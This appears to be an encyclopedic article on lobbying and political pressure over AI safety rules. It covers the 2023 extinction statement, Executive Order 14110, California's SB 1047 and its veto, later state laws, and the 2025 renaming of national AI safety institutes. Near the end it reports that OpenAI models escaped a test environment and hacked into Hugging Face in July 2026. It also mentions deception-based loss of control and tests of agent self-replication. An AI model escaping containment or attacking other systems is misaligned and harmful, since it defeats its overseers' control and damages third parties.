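# Political pressure on AI safety advocacy: churches, technology investors and governments in the debate over AI rules

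## Who takes part in the debate, and how pressure can change policy

AI safety advocacy is public work to promote measures against serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers, nonprofits, companies and private citizens all take part, and their proposals range from safety tests before a product's release to international treaties. Advocates focus on frontier models, which are the AI models at or near the most capable of their time.

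They worry mostly about misuse, loss of control and concentration of power. Misuse means deliberately using a model to do harm, such as designing a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's computers. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. Concentration of power means that a few companies or governments own the strongest systems and gain lasting power over everyone else. The most extreme worry is existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control.

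Advocates weigh these worries differently. In *The AI factions*, a guide to the American debate, Gage (2026) separates a safety camp, which fears that advanced AI itself could be catastrophic, from a populist camp, which cares mainly about who controls it. The two camps can want the same law for different reasons.

### The warnings of 2023

Researchers had discussed existential risk from AI for years before heads of government took it up in public in 2023. On 30 May that year, the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed as signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. The chief executives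 of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

The sentence does not call for a law, an agency or a limit on anything, which is probably partly why so many people signed it. The organisers wrote in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the page that carries the signatures, that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to make the number of worried experts common knowledge. They wrote in their forum announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, that they hoped to bring the subject further into the "overton window", the range of ideas that a politician can discuss without looking foolish.

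By that measure they did well. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the statement and said his government was "looking very carefully at this", as STV News reported in *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. On 13 September, European Commission president von der Leyen (2023) read the whole statement to the European Parliament and called for a global panel on AI modelled on the one for climate science.

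The United States went beyond speeches on 30 October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and a successor can cancel it without a vote in Congress. President Donald Trump revoked this one in January 2025, and the Federal Register (2025) has since referred to it as "the revoked Executive Order". The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) sets out eight principles: safety and security, innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and leadership abroad. Extinction was at most one part of the order. The principle on competition also touches on the worry about concentrated power, since it told agencies to address the risks of dominant firms' control of chips, computing power, cloud storage and data.

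The part of the order that matters most to safety advocates is in Section 4. Its key term is "dual-use foundation model", which the order defines as a model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. The order gives three examples of such tasks. Two involve misuse, namely helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and automatically finding and exploiting software flaws. The third involves loss of control, with the model evading human control through deception.

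Companies that were building such models, or planning to, had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected finished models from theft, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, this applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> mathematical operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second also had to report. A cluster running at that speed would reach the general threshold in about twelve days. The reporting rules required disclosure but did not require a licence or prohibit anyone from training a model.

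### Companies, governments and churches

Technology companies and their investors bring money, jobs and expertise to the debate. The expertise matters because few people outside the companies have trained a frontier model, so a legislator who wants to know whether a rule is workable often has to ask the firms it would apply to.

Technology investors and companies fund both sides of the debate. Gage reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each to Leading the Future, a political network that wants one light federal law in place of state rules, while Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that wants binding rules for the leading developers. All of these donors have a commercial interest in the outcome. The investors' companies would pay for compliance, and a large developer that asks for rules may bear the cost more easily than its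 rivals. Opponents of regulation therefore often allege regulatory capture, in which a regulated company or industry shapes the rules to its own advantage.

"Groups for lighter rules" and "groups for stricter rules" describe what the two camps ask for better than the usual names, "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety", because politicians have used "pro-innovation" for very different policies. The day after the extinction statement, Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, described the British government's light-touch policy, which ministers called "pro-innovation". In September 2023, von der Leyen used the same word for the European Union's AI Act, a comprehensive law.

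Governments face pressure and also exert it, by passing laws, signing and canceling contracts, and opening investigations. In the United States, the federal and state governments also fight over who gets to decide. The main legal term in that fight is preemption, which means a federal rule overrides state laws on the same matter. Groups that want lighter rules can gain more from one preemption law with weak standards than from winning separately in all fifty states.

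Churches bring moral authority, large memberships and an international reach that few lobby groups could match, but they have no chips to sell or large contracts to award. The Catholic Church can also issue an encyclical, a letter in which a pope sets out Catholic teaching. An encyclical carries moral authority but has no legal force over states or companies. A pope cannot make a developer publish test results, but he can tell Catholic voters, legislators and engineers that they have a duty to care about such results.

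### Five means of pressure

**Campaign money** can change policy through elections. In the United States, a super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts but may not give money to candidates. It makes independent expenditures, which means reported spending for or against a candidate without coordination with any campaign. Super PACs must report their donors, but the Congressional Research Service, in *Super PACs in Federal Elections*, warns that the original source of the money may stay hidden. One reason is that donors can give through a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that may campaign and need not name its donors publicly. If the nonprofit then gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's report shows only the nonprofit's name. Campaigning must not be the nonprofit's primary activity, according to Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation, but how to measure that is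 less clear. The Congressional Research Service, in *501(c)(4)s and Campaign Activity*, notes criticism of the tax authority for giving no guidance. Gage counts $72.3 million in spending by AI-focused super PACs up to 6 November 2026, of which $44.4 million came from groups that favor stricter rules.

Lobbying on a bill's text is cheaper and attracts less attention. Suppose a bill copies the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations from Biden's order, and a company persuades the committee to change one digit, raising it to 10<sup>27</sup>. The law would then no longer cover models trained with between 10<sup>26</sup> and 10<sup>27</sup> operations, though the bill's title, sponsors and press coverage could stay the same.

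**Legal or purchasing power** belongs mainly to governments. Biden used legal power when he imposed his reporting duty under the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct private industry for national defence, so he needed no new vote in Congress. Purchasing power is even easier to use, because a ministry can write a condition into its contracts, and a supplier that refuses it loses the business.

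**Public accusation** makes it harder to take part in the debate. In September 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), wrote to the head of RAND, a research organisation that advises governments. He alleged that RAND had played "an outsized role in drafting" Biden's order, and tied its work to $16 million from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. He gave RAND two weeks to identify all staff who had worked on the order. The letter is partisan, and much of it concerns alleged censorship of social media. But an organisation that receives such a letter needs time and legal help to answer it, whether or not the charge is fair, and others in the field may decide to keep quieter.

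Moral framing changes what kind of question people think they are answering. The extinction statement did this by listing AI alongside nuclear war. If the comparison holds, complaints about compliance costs sound petty. People who want faster development can also use moral framing, by counting the patients who would die waiting for a medicine that AI might have found sooner.

### How to judge whether pressure worked

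People who run a campaign tend to claim credit for the result, and their opponents tend to blame them for it, so neither side's account is reliable evidence that the campaign changed the policy. It helps to compare the policy's text before and after the pressure, check the timing, look for the reasons decision-makers gave (preferably under questioning or in private papers), and consider what else could have produced the same outcome.

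The British government was already interested in AI safety when the extinction statement appeared in 2023. According to the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), Sunak discussed "existential threats" with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, six days before the statement appeared, and a taskforce with £100 million and a remit that included AI safety already existed. The three executives, who all signed the statement, may well have helped to start the government's interest. That October, Sunak announced a government institute to test new models, as LBC reported in *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority*. In the EU, von der Leyen quoted the statement word for word, so it had reached her, but the AI Act was already before the Parliament when she spoke.

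Similar wording alone does not prove that an organisation influenced a policy. In his letter, Cruz pointed out that Biden's order contained all six recommendations that a RAND official had given to Congress on 19 September 2023, less than six weeks before the signing. The official may have been describing ideas that were already in the White House draft, or both may have drawn on proposals in general circulation. RAND's own statements are better evidence. By Cruz's account, its president had acknowledged helping with the order, and a spokesperson described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND very likely contributed something, but the six matches do not show how much of section 4 would have been different without it.

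The influence of money is similarly hard to judge, because donors choose whom to fund. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) traced how the academic Ben Buchanan moved from a Georgetown University centre that had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy to Biden's White House, where he worked on limiting chip exports to China. Anthropic, in which Open Philanthropy's main donor had invested, later argued for keeping those limits. Buchanan told the newspaper that he answered only to the president and senior staff. The newspaper conceded that donors often back people who already agree with them. If that happened here, the grants may have given Buchanan's views more influence without changing them.

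The last check is the hardest, and an invented example helps explain it. A state senate with 40 members considers a bill that would require frontier model developers to publish safety plans and pay a fee for inspectors. Because of the fee, the bill needs a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes. In March, the sponsor privately counts 22 senators in favour, 14 against and 4 undecided. In April, an industry group starts a $3 million advertising and lobbying campaign. In June, the bill fails, with 19 votes for and 21 against. Three supporters have changed sides, and two of them explain their vote using a phrase from the group's leaflet.

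Three of the checks point to the campaign. The senators shifted after it began, their stated reasons echo it, and the bill's text never changed, so the text can't explain the shift. But the bill would have failed even without the campaign, because if all four undecided senators had voted yes, the sponsor would still have had only 26 votes. The campaign therefore probably influenced senators but did not decide the result. This conclusion assumes that the sponsor would not have dropped the fee. Without the fee, the bill would have needed only a simple majority of 21, and she had 22 votes. The conclusion also depends on her starting count. If she had had 29 firm supporters in March, the same advertisements and the same June vote would be strong evidence that the campaign defeated the bill.

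Real cases seldom include an earlier private count to compare with the result. After the 2026 midterm elections, Gage found that all ten general-election candidates opposed by one or both of two populist groups had lost. She added that most were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, which makes the effect of the groups' spending hard to separate from the national swing.

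For each dispute between 2023 and 2026, then, there are four questions to answer:

1. What did the people who applied the pressure demand?
2. By what means did they press for it?
3. What in the policy moved?
4. How strong is the evidence that the pressure moved it?

The answer to the third question should come from the text of the law, order or contract, not from what campaigners on either side later claimed. The answer to the fourth will often be less well supported, because a changed text is public but the reasons for changing it usually are not.

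## California's SB 1047 and the campaign against it

Biden's order made developers report on their largest models but left them to decide how safe those models had to be. On 7 February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco who has since won a seat in Congress, introduced a California bill, SB 1047, that went further. It would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophe and exposed them to lawsuits if they did not. Wiener drew heavily on Biden's order and argued that California had to act because Congress had passed no law of its own. The bill applied to any company doing business in the state, wherever it was based.

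### What the bill required

The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million. The operations threshold came from Biden's order, and the bill added the cost threshold. A company could also become responsible by fine-tuning someone else's covered model (training it further on new data), but only if it used at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations costing more than $10 million.

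The bill's main duties all concerned "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model operating with little human oversight in ways that would be crimes if a person did the same. The definition covered other harms of similar severity, but excluded harms caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

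Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for dangerous abilities, which safeguards it would use and when it would order a shutdown. The developer had to publish the protocol, leaving out trade secrets and anything that would endanger the public. Before release, it had to test the model and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not release the model if there was an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm.

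The bill would also have required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, have a senior executive sign an annual statement of compliance, and report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours. It would have protected employees from retaliation for reporting a dangerous model to the state, even if their employer had broken no law. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check the identity of customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model.

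The Attorney General could sue over violations. If a violation caused death, injury, damage to property or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, that meant up to $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for a later one, in addition to damages. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider the quality of its protocol, whether it had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers. A company with a serious protocol would therefore have a better defence, but could still be held liable.

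### What changed in August 2024, and who asked for it

The Senate passed an earlier version by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May. Until August, the bill would have created a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe. Executives would have had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, and the state could have sought large penalties before anyone was harmed.

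In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill as written but would if she accepted all its amendments. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Anthropic had spent months drafting its own safety policy, and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch. It proposed that the state require each company to publish a safety plan but let the company decide what the plan contained. The state would punish companies that lied about their plans, and companies would share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe.

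Wiener amended the bill on 15 August. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, lists the changes. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division, the perjury clause and a rule on uniform prices for computing power. The pricing rule had been section 22605, so the final text skips from section 22604 to section 22606. Civil penalties now applied only after actual harm or an imminent danger. "Reasonable care", a familiar standard in injury cases, replaced "reasonable assurance", and anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning had no duties under the bill. Anthropic had asked for each of these changes or something close to it.

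Anthropic did not get all the changes it wanted. The bill kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, though Anthropic had asked for 15 days. It also kept the identity checks on cloud customers and the catch-all category of harm. The Government Operations Agency, an existing department, took over some of the abolished division's powers and gained the power to issue binding rules for auditors. The bill became more demanding in one respect, requiring developers to publish redacted protocols and audit reports instead of only filing them with the state.

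Calvin credited conversations with companies, academics and open-source developers in general, and Microsoft had also proposed substantial amendments, so some of the edits may have had several sources. But the edits closely matched the details of the letter and came three weeks after it, so Anthropic very likely shaped the text. According to the Los Angeles Times (2024), some people thought the changes weakened the bill while improving its chances in the Assembly.

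On 21 August, in a second letter, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the new bill was about halfway between the original and its own version. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that "we are not certain of this". He still worried about the rules for auditors and the Attorney General's power to seek court orders before harm had occurred. Amodei did not ask Newsom to sign the bill, though people often describe the letter as support. He also blamed the bill's backers for some of the opposition, because they had been slow to remove burdens that did little for safety.

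### The two sides

Most opponents stayed opposed. The investors among them included Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm of the two donors behind Leading the Future, and Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups. Google and Meta sent Wiener letters of concern, and Meta warned that the bill could make California a bad place to develop AI. OpenAI wanted the federal government to set the rules, according to *Anthropic says California AI bill's benefits likely outweigh costs*, a Reuters story republished by the broker XM. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, called the requirements premature and asked for a veto in its *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024).

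Opposition from Democrats in Congress probably mattered more to Governor Newsom, a fellow Democrat. Eight House members from California wrote to him on 15 August, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also opposed the bill. Two of the eight, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), then reviewed the amended version. They welcomed the public reporting and the whistleblower protections, but told the Speaker of the Assembly that AI safety was "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge". They argued that a law cannot sensibly require tests and standards that researchers have not yet worked out, and that Congress, not a state, should decide.

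Researchers were as sharply divided over the bill as politicians. Hinton and Bengio supported it, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them and was Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed it, as did Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and the AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng. Elon Musk backed it, although his company xAI would have had to comply. The sponsors were the Center for AI Safety's political arm, the youth group Encode Justice and Economic Security California. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA wrote in favour, and on 9 September at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI asked Newsom to sign the bill.

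### How the objections hold up against the text

Some opponents warned that founders could go to jail. Before 15 August, the bill's perjury clause gave this warning a narrow basis, but perjury means knowingly swearing to something false, so an honest mistake about a model's safety would not have qualified. The amended bill contained no new criminal penalties. As Calvin noted, California's ordinary law against giving public agencies false documents still applied, as it does to any company filing with the state.

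Developers of open models publish the parameters, also called weights, so that anyone can download, run and change the model. Critics had a better objection here, that a developer could never shut down copies on other people's computers. But the shutdown duty in the final text covered only copies under the developer's control.

But the developer also had to take reasonable care that copies and modified versions would not cause critical harm. Suppose a company's tests showed that its model could help an amateur build a biological weapon once someone had removed the safeguards. The company could still have offered the model through its own website, where it could watch for misuse, but it could hardly have published the weights. Supporters thought the law should work this way. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who co-founded Creative Commons, argued that developers would trust and use open models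 more if the models were safer. Calvin also pointed out that a developer was liable only if its model had materially helped the attacker.

Lofgren and Eshoo replied that the bill would push companies towards keeping their best models closed, and that someone in another state could publish a dangerous model anyway. On the second point, they overlooked that the bill covered any company doing business in California, though not a foreign laboratory with no business there. They were right on the first point. The bill would not have made open models impossible, but companies releasing the most expensive ones would have faced a legal risk that they could more easily avoid by keeping them closed. The bill was also poorly drafted. Read literally, its definition of a modified version left out any copy fine-tuned for less than $10 million, far more than it usually costs to remove a model's safeguards.

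The claim that the bill covered start-ups was mostly wrong. From 2027 the Government Operations Agency could have changed the number of operations in the threshold, but it could not have lowered the $100 million floor on training cost. A start-up that could spend that much on one training run would have been covered, but it would not have been small by ordinary standards. It was more plausible that the bill would harm start-ups indirectly, because many build their products on other companies' open models and would lose out if fewer of those models were available.

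Lofgren and Eshoo also raised regulatory capture, arguing that if only a few large firms had to comply, those firms would influence the regulator. The bill gave the AI industry one of nine seats on its supervisory board and barred board members from holding a financial interest in a regulated company. Those rules would not have stopped lobbying, but it is hard to see the bill as favoring the big developers when OpenAI, Google and Meta all objected to it.

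The remaining complaint was that a model's size is a poor measure of its danger. Using size was still practical, because a developer knows its computing budget before training starts but can't know what the finished model will be able to do. The threshold only determined who had to run the tests. But the bill would not have covered a specialised biology model trained for $5 million, even though such a model could be more dangerous than a chatbot trained for $150 million. Biden's order had addressed this gap with a lower threshold for biological models, but Wiener's bill had no such provision. Because the $100 million floor was in the statute, only the legislature could have closed the gap.

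### Votes and polls

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to the amended version by 30 to 9 the next day. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office on the day of the Assembly vote, gave the result as 49 to 15, but the roll call in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* shows 48 members in favour.

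Both sides claimed that the public agreed with them. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, polled Californians and found that about 59% supported the bill in July, 65% in early August and 70% in late August. The California Chamber of Commerce found 28% in favour and 46% against.

The difference comes largely from the wording of the questions. The Chamber told people that the bill would make "small startup companies" risk tens of millions of dollars in fines for not obeying "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave the state. This was badly misleading, because the bill's threshold was $100 million in training spending, which no small start-up reaches, and the largest penalty for a first violation at that threshold was $10 million. The institute's question described safety tests and liability for companies that failed to take "appropriate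 precautions", which few people would oppose, and mentioned no costs or objections. Two more polls, conducted for sponsors of the bill, found support of 77% and 78%, with questions that listed disasters such as biological weapons and a failed power grid. The polls suggest that most people liked the idea of mandatory safety tests, but they are weak evidence about this bill, which few respondents can have read.

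### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) mainly objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, and applied strict standards to even basic functions if a large model performed them. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

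The objection about basic functions was partly right. A developer would have needed a safety protocol even if customers used its model only to summarise emails, but the protocol would have covered only weapons, cyberattacks and comparable disasters. The first two objections were also in tension. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the obvious remedy is a bill that covers more companies. Wiener complained about this at the time, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*.

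Despite the veto, Newsom wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that a state law "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing. He announced at the same time a group of experts, including Fei-Fei Li, to help the state design workable rules. He also mentioned that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. The bill's sponsors used the same figure in their own statement to argue that the veto was a setback for the whole world.

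### How much the campaign achieved

The evidence that industry pressure changed the bill is strongest for the August amendments. Anthropic asked for specific changes in writing, and many of them appeared in the text within weeks, though Anthropic said many others did not. Calvin, writing for the sponsors, also said the amendments responded to concerns from industry and others. Anthropic's conditional offer of support probably achieved more than outright opposition did, because it gave Wiener specific edits to make.

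The campaign had less success in the legislature. The number of senators voting against the bill rose from one in May to nine in August, even though the bill had become milder, which suggests that opponents changed some minds. But the bill still passed both houses easily. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The bill had passed with 30 votes in the Senate, three more than an override needed, and 48 in the Assembly, six too few. The legislature let the 30 November deadline pass without an override.

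The veto is harder to attribute. It followed months of what Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, called "staunch resistance" from Silicon Valley, and CalChamber (2024) thanked Newsom the same day. His call for evidence and his concern for innovation resemble the arguments of Lofgren and Eshoo, but he rejected their view, shared by OpenAI, that the state should defer to Congress. He also did not mention jail, open models or start-ups, the subjects of the loudest warnings.

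Newsom may simply have disliked the bill. He had signed more than a dozen narrower AI bills in the previous 30 days, so he had no general objection to regulating the industry, though those bills may also have had fewer powerful opponents. No private papers or testimony establish why he vetoed SB 1047. The campaign probably made the veto more likely, particularly by giving him the support of senior Democrats, but there is no evidence that he would have signed the bill without it.

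### The duties that came back

Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto and after the expert group had published its report. Wiener's office said the bill turned the companies' voluntary safety commitments into law. New York followed in December 2025 with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, who later lost a race for Congress. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only on condition that the legislature amend it to be closer to California's law. By October 2026 Illinois also had a law, SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

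| Law | Status | Parts of SB 1047 that returned |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Signed 29 September 2025, in force since 1 January 2026 | Published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
| RAISE Act, New York, as amended | Signed 19 December 2025, takes effect 1 January 2027 | Published safety plans, incident reports |
| SB 315, Illinois | Enacted by October 2026 | Published safety plans, incident reports |
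| SB 813, California | Signed 9 September 2026 | A framework for independent audits |

SB 53 is much closer to what Anthropic proposed in July 2024 than to SB 1047. Companies publish their own plans and face penalties for breaking or misrepresenting them. They normally have 15 days to report a serious incident, as Anthropic had asked. The law kept SB 1047's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which makes it harder to believe that model size was Newsom's real reason for vetoing the earlier bill. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI expressed support for New York's law while calling for a federal one. By then the federal government had begun trying to override state AI laws, so a mild state law may have looked better to the companies than it had in 2024.

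SB 53 omitted SB 1047's shutdown duty, its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and its special liability rules. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lawmakers weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry, giving up safety and liability provisions. Anthropic's 2024 proposal had centered on liability for catastrophes, so even the company most sympathetic to regulation got a weaker law than it had said it wanted.

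The missing duties became relevant in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he accused the company of violating a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices by testing, without proper safeguards, models that it knew to be dangerous. SB 1047 would have let him enforce a duty of care written for frontier models, with penalties that grew with the cost of training. He might still have had trouble using the bill, because its ban on using a dangerous model made an exception for "reasonable evaluation", and he would have had to persuade a court that OpenAI's tests were not reasonable.

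## The Paris summit of 2025 and the change in what governments called safety

While California argued over one bill, national governments dealt with AI safety mainly through summits and public testing bodies. Neither could force a company to do anything, so their effect depended heavily on what governments meant by "safety". In 2025 the British and American governments dropped the word from the names of their testing bodies.

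### From Bletchley Park to the safety institutes

On 1 November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, through deliberate misuse or loss of control. The signatories agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks, develop their own policies and meet again. They did not promise to pass laws, and they recommended a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach.

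"Safety" also covered much more than catastrophe at the time. The declaration mentions bias, privacy and fairness. Vice President Kamala Harris made the same point more forcefully in London that day, arguing that discrimination and disinformation could feel existential to the people they harmed (White House, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

Britain turned its AI taskforce into an AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced its own institute at the 2023 summit (Privacy Laws & Business, *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI*, 2023). The institutes employed researchers to test frontier models, ideally before release, but neither could require a company to hand over a model. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Late that year the two institutes jointly tested new models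 from Anthropic and OpenAI before the companies released them.

### Early 2025

On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order, which ended the duty to report on large training runs. On 11 February, Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. More than 60 countries signed the summit's joint statement, but the United States and Britain did not (Associated Press, 2025).

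The Paris statement dealt mostly with access to AI, sustainability and inclusion, and said little about catastrophic risk, so the two refusals to sign it were not necessarily a rejection of safety. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and did not address the harder questions about national security. By that explanation, Britain wanted more about serious risks, though ministers also had an obvious interest in staying close to Washington.

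Three days after Vance's speech, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the British institute the AI Security Institute. On 3 June, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The summits continued without "safety" in their titles. India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The United States did endorse that summit's voluntary declaration, but its delegation again rejected global governance of AI.

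### Vance's argument and the replies

In the transcript, Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), Vance said that those asking for safety rules are very often companies that already dominate the market, so politicians should ask whether a proposed rule helps the public or the incumbent. As an example, he said Europe's data protection law left small firms to choose between endless compliance costs and the risk of huge fines, and led some to block European users altogether.

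Vance also argued that heavy regulation would weaken America's allies. AI needs reliable power and advanced chips, and he thought too many friendly countries were driving out industry and power generation. He said authoritarian states were stealing AI, using it for surveillance and propaganda, and would sell subsidised technology to anyone who failed to build their own. He promised to protect American AI from theft and misuse, but said the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

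Vance also said that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on US technology companies. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praised the speech as a rejection of European-style precaution.

Safety researchers mostly responded that the risks were urgent. Yoshua Bengio, who had just led an international scientific report on AI risks, said that, given the science, world leaders needed to take the risks much more seriously and that the summit had missed the chance to do so. Anthropic's Dario Amodei also called it a "missed opportunity" and wanted the next summit to address security risks and the speed of progress. Vance's supporters could discount Amodei's response because Anthropic is the kind of company Vance had in mind, but they could not discount Bengio's on those grounds, since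 he is an academic and does not sell a frontier model.

Neither reply really answered Vance's best point, the one about incumbents. Fixed compliance costs are harder on small firms, but a rule can exempt those firms, as SB 1047 did. Vance's test is a good reason to read a company's proposal closely. It doesn't show whether the danger is real, because a company can profit from a rule that the public also needs.

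The argument about rivals has a similar gap. If an American developer is careless with a model that can break into power grids, a foreign government may steal it. Slower regulation would then have helped the rival. Vance promised to prevent such theft but did not explain what would make companies secure their models if no rule required it.

### What changed at the institutes

Kyle insisted that the British institute's work "won't change". In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he announced a new team on criminal misuse and closer ties with defence scientists. The same announcement ruled out a focus on "bias or freedom of speech". The institute's original remit had ranged from social harms such as bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI, so this narrowed its work. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward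 Innovation Over Safety* called the change a significant departure.

Loss of control stayed within the institute's narrower remit. Ten days after the renaming, Kyle cited Bengio's report in a statement to Parliament and warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In April 2025 the institute released RepliBench, which tests whether AI agents can copy themselves onto other computers, and in July it announced a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under control.

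The American change went further. In its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, the US Department of Commerce told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The statement's task list does not include loss of control. The department also told CAISI, a testing body, to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Another new task was to assess rivals' systems, and that September CAISI evaluated models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

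| | British institute | American institute |
|---|---|---|
| Later names | AI Security Institute, from February 2025 | CAISI, from June 2025; a second new name by November 2026 |
| Dropped from the remit | Bias and freedom of speech | Loss of control is missing from the 2025 task list |
| Added | Criminal misuse, closer defence ties | Assessing rivals' models, opposing foreign regulation |
| Money | £100 million for the original taskforce; roughly $80 million a year in 2026 | Up to $10 million in 2024; about $10 million a year in 2026 |

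The institutes' budgets changed less than their names. The American institute, by then called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Congress had set aside only up to $10 million for the American institute under Biden, so the gap is not evidence of a cut under Trump.

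Observers disagreed about what the renamings meant. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours stricter rules, MacKenzie saw the American institute's "core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition. MacKenzie was largely right about testing on weapons and hacking, and Carvao was right about the rest of the remit. A group that wanted good relations with the new administration also had a reason to stress continuity.

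In Britain, people who worked on present harms had the most to complain about. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute criticised the turn towards defence and national security, where it thought frontier models carried significant risks of their own. An advocate worried mainly about extinction could have welcomed the narrower remit.

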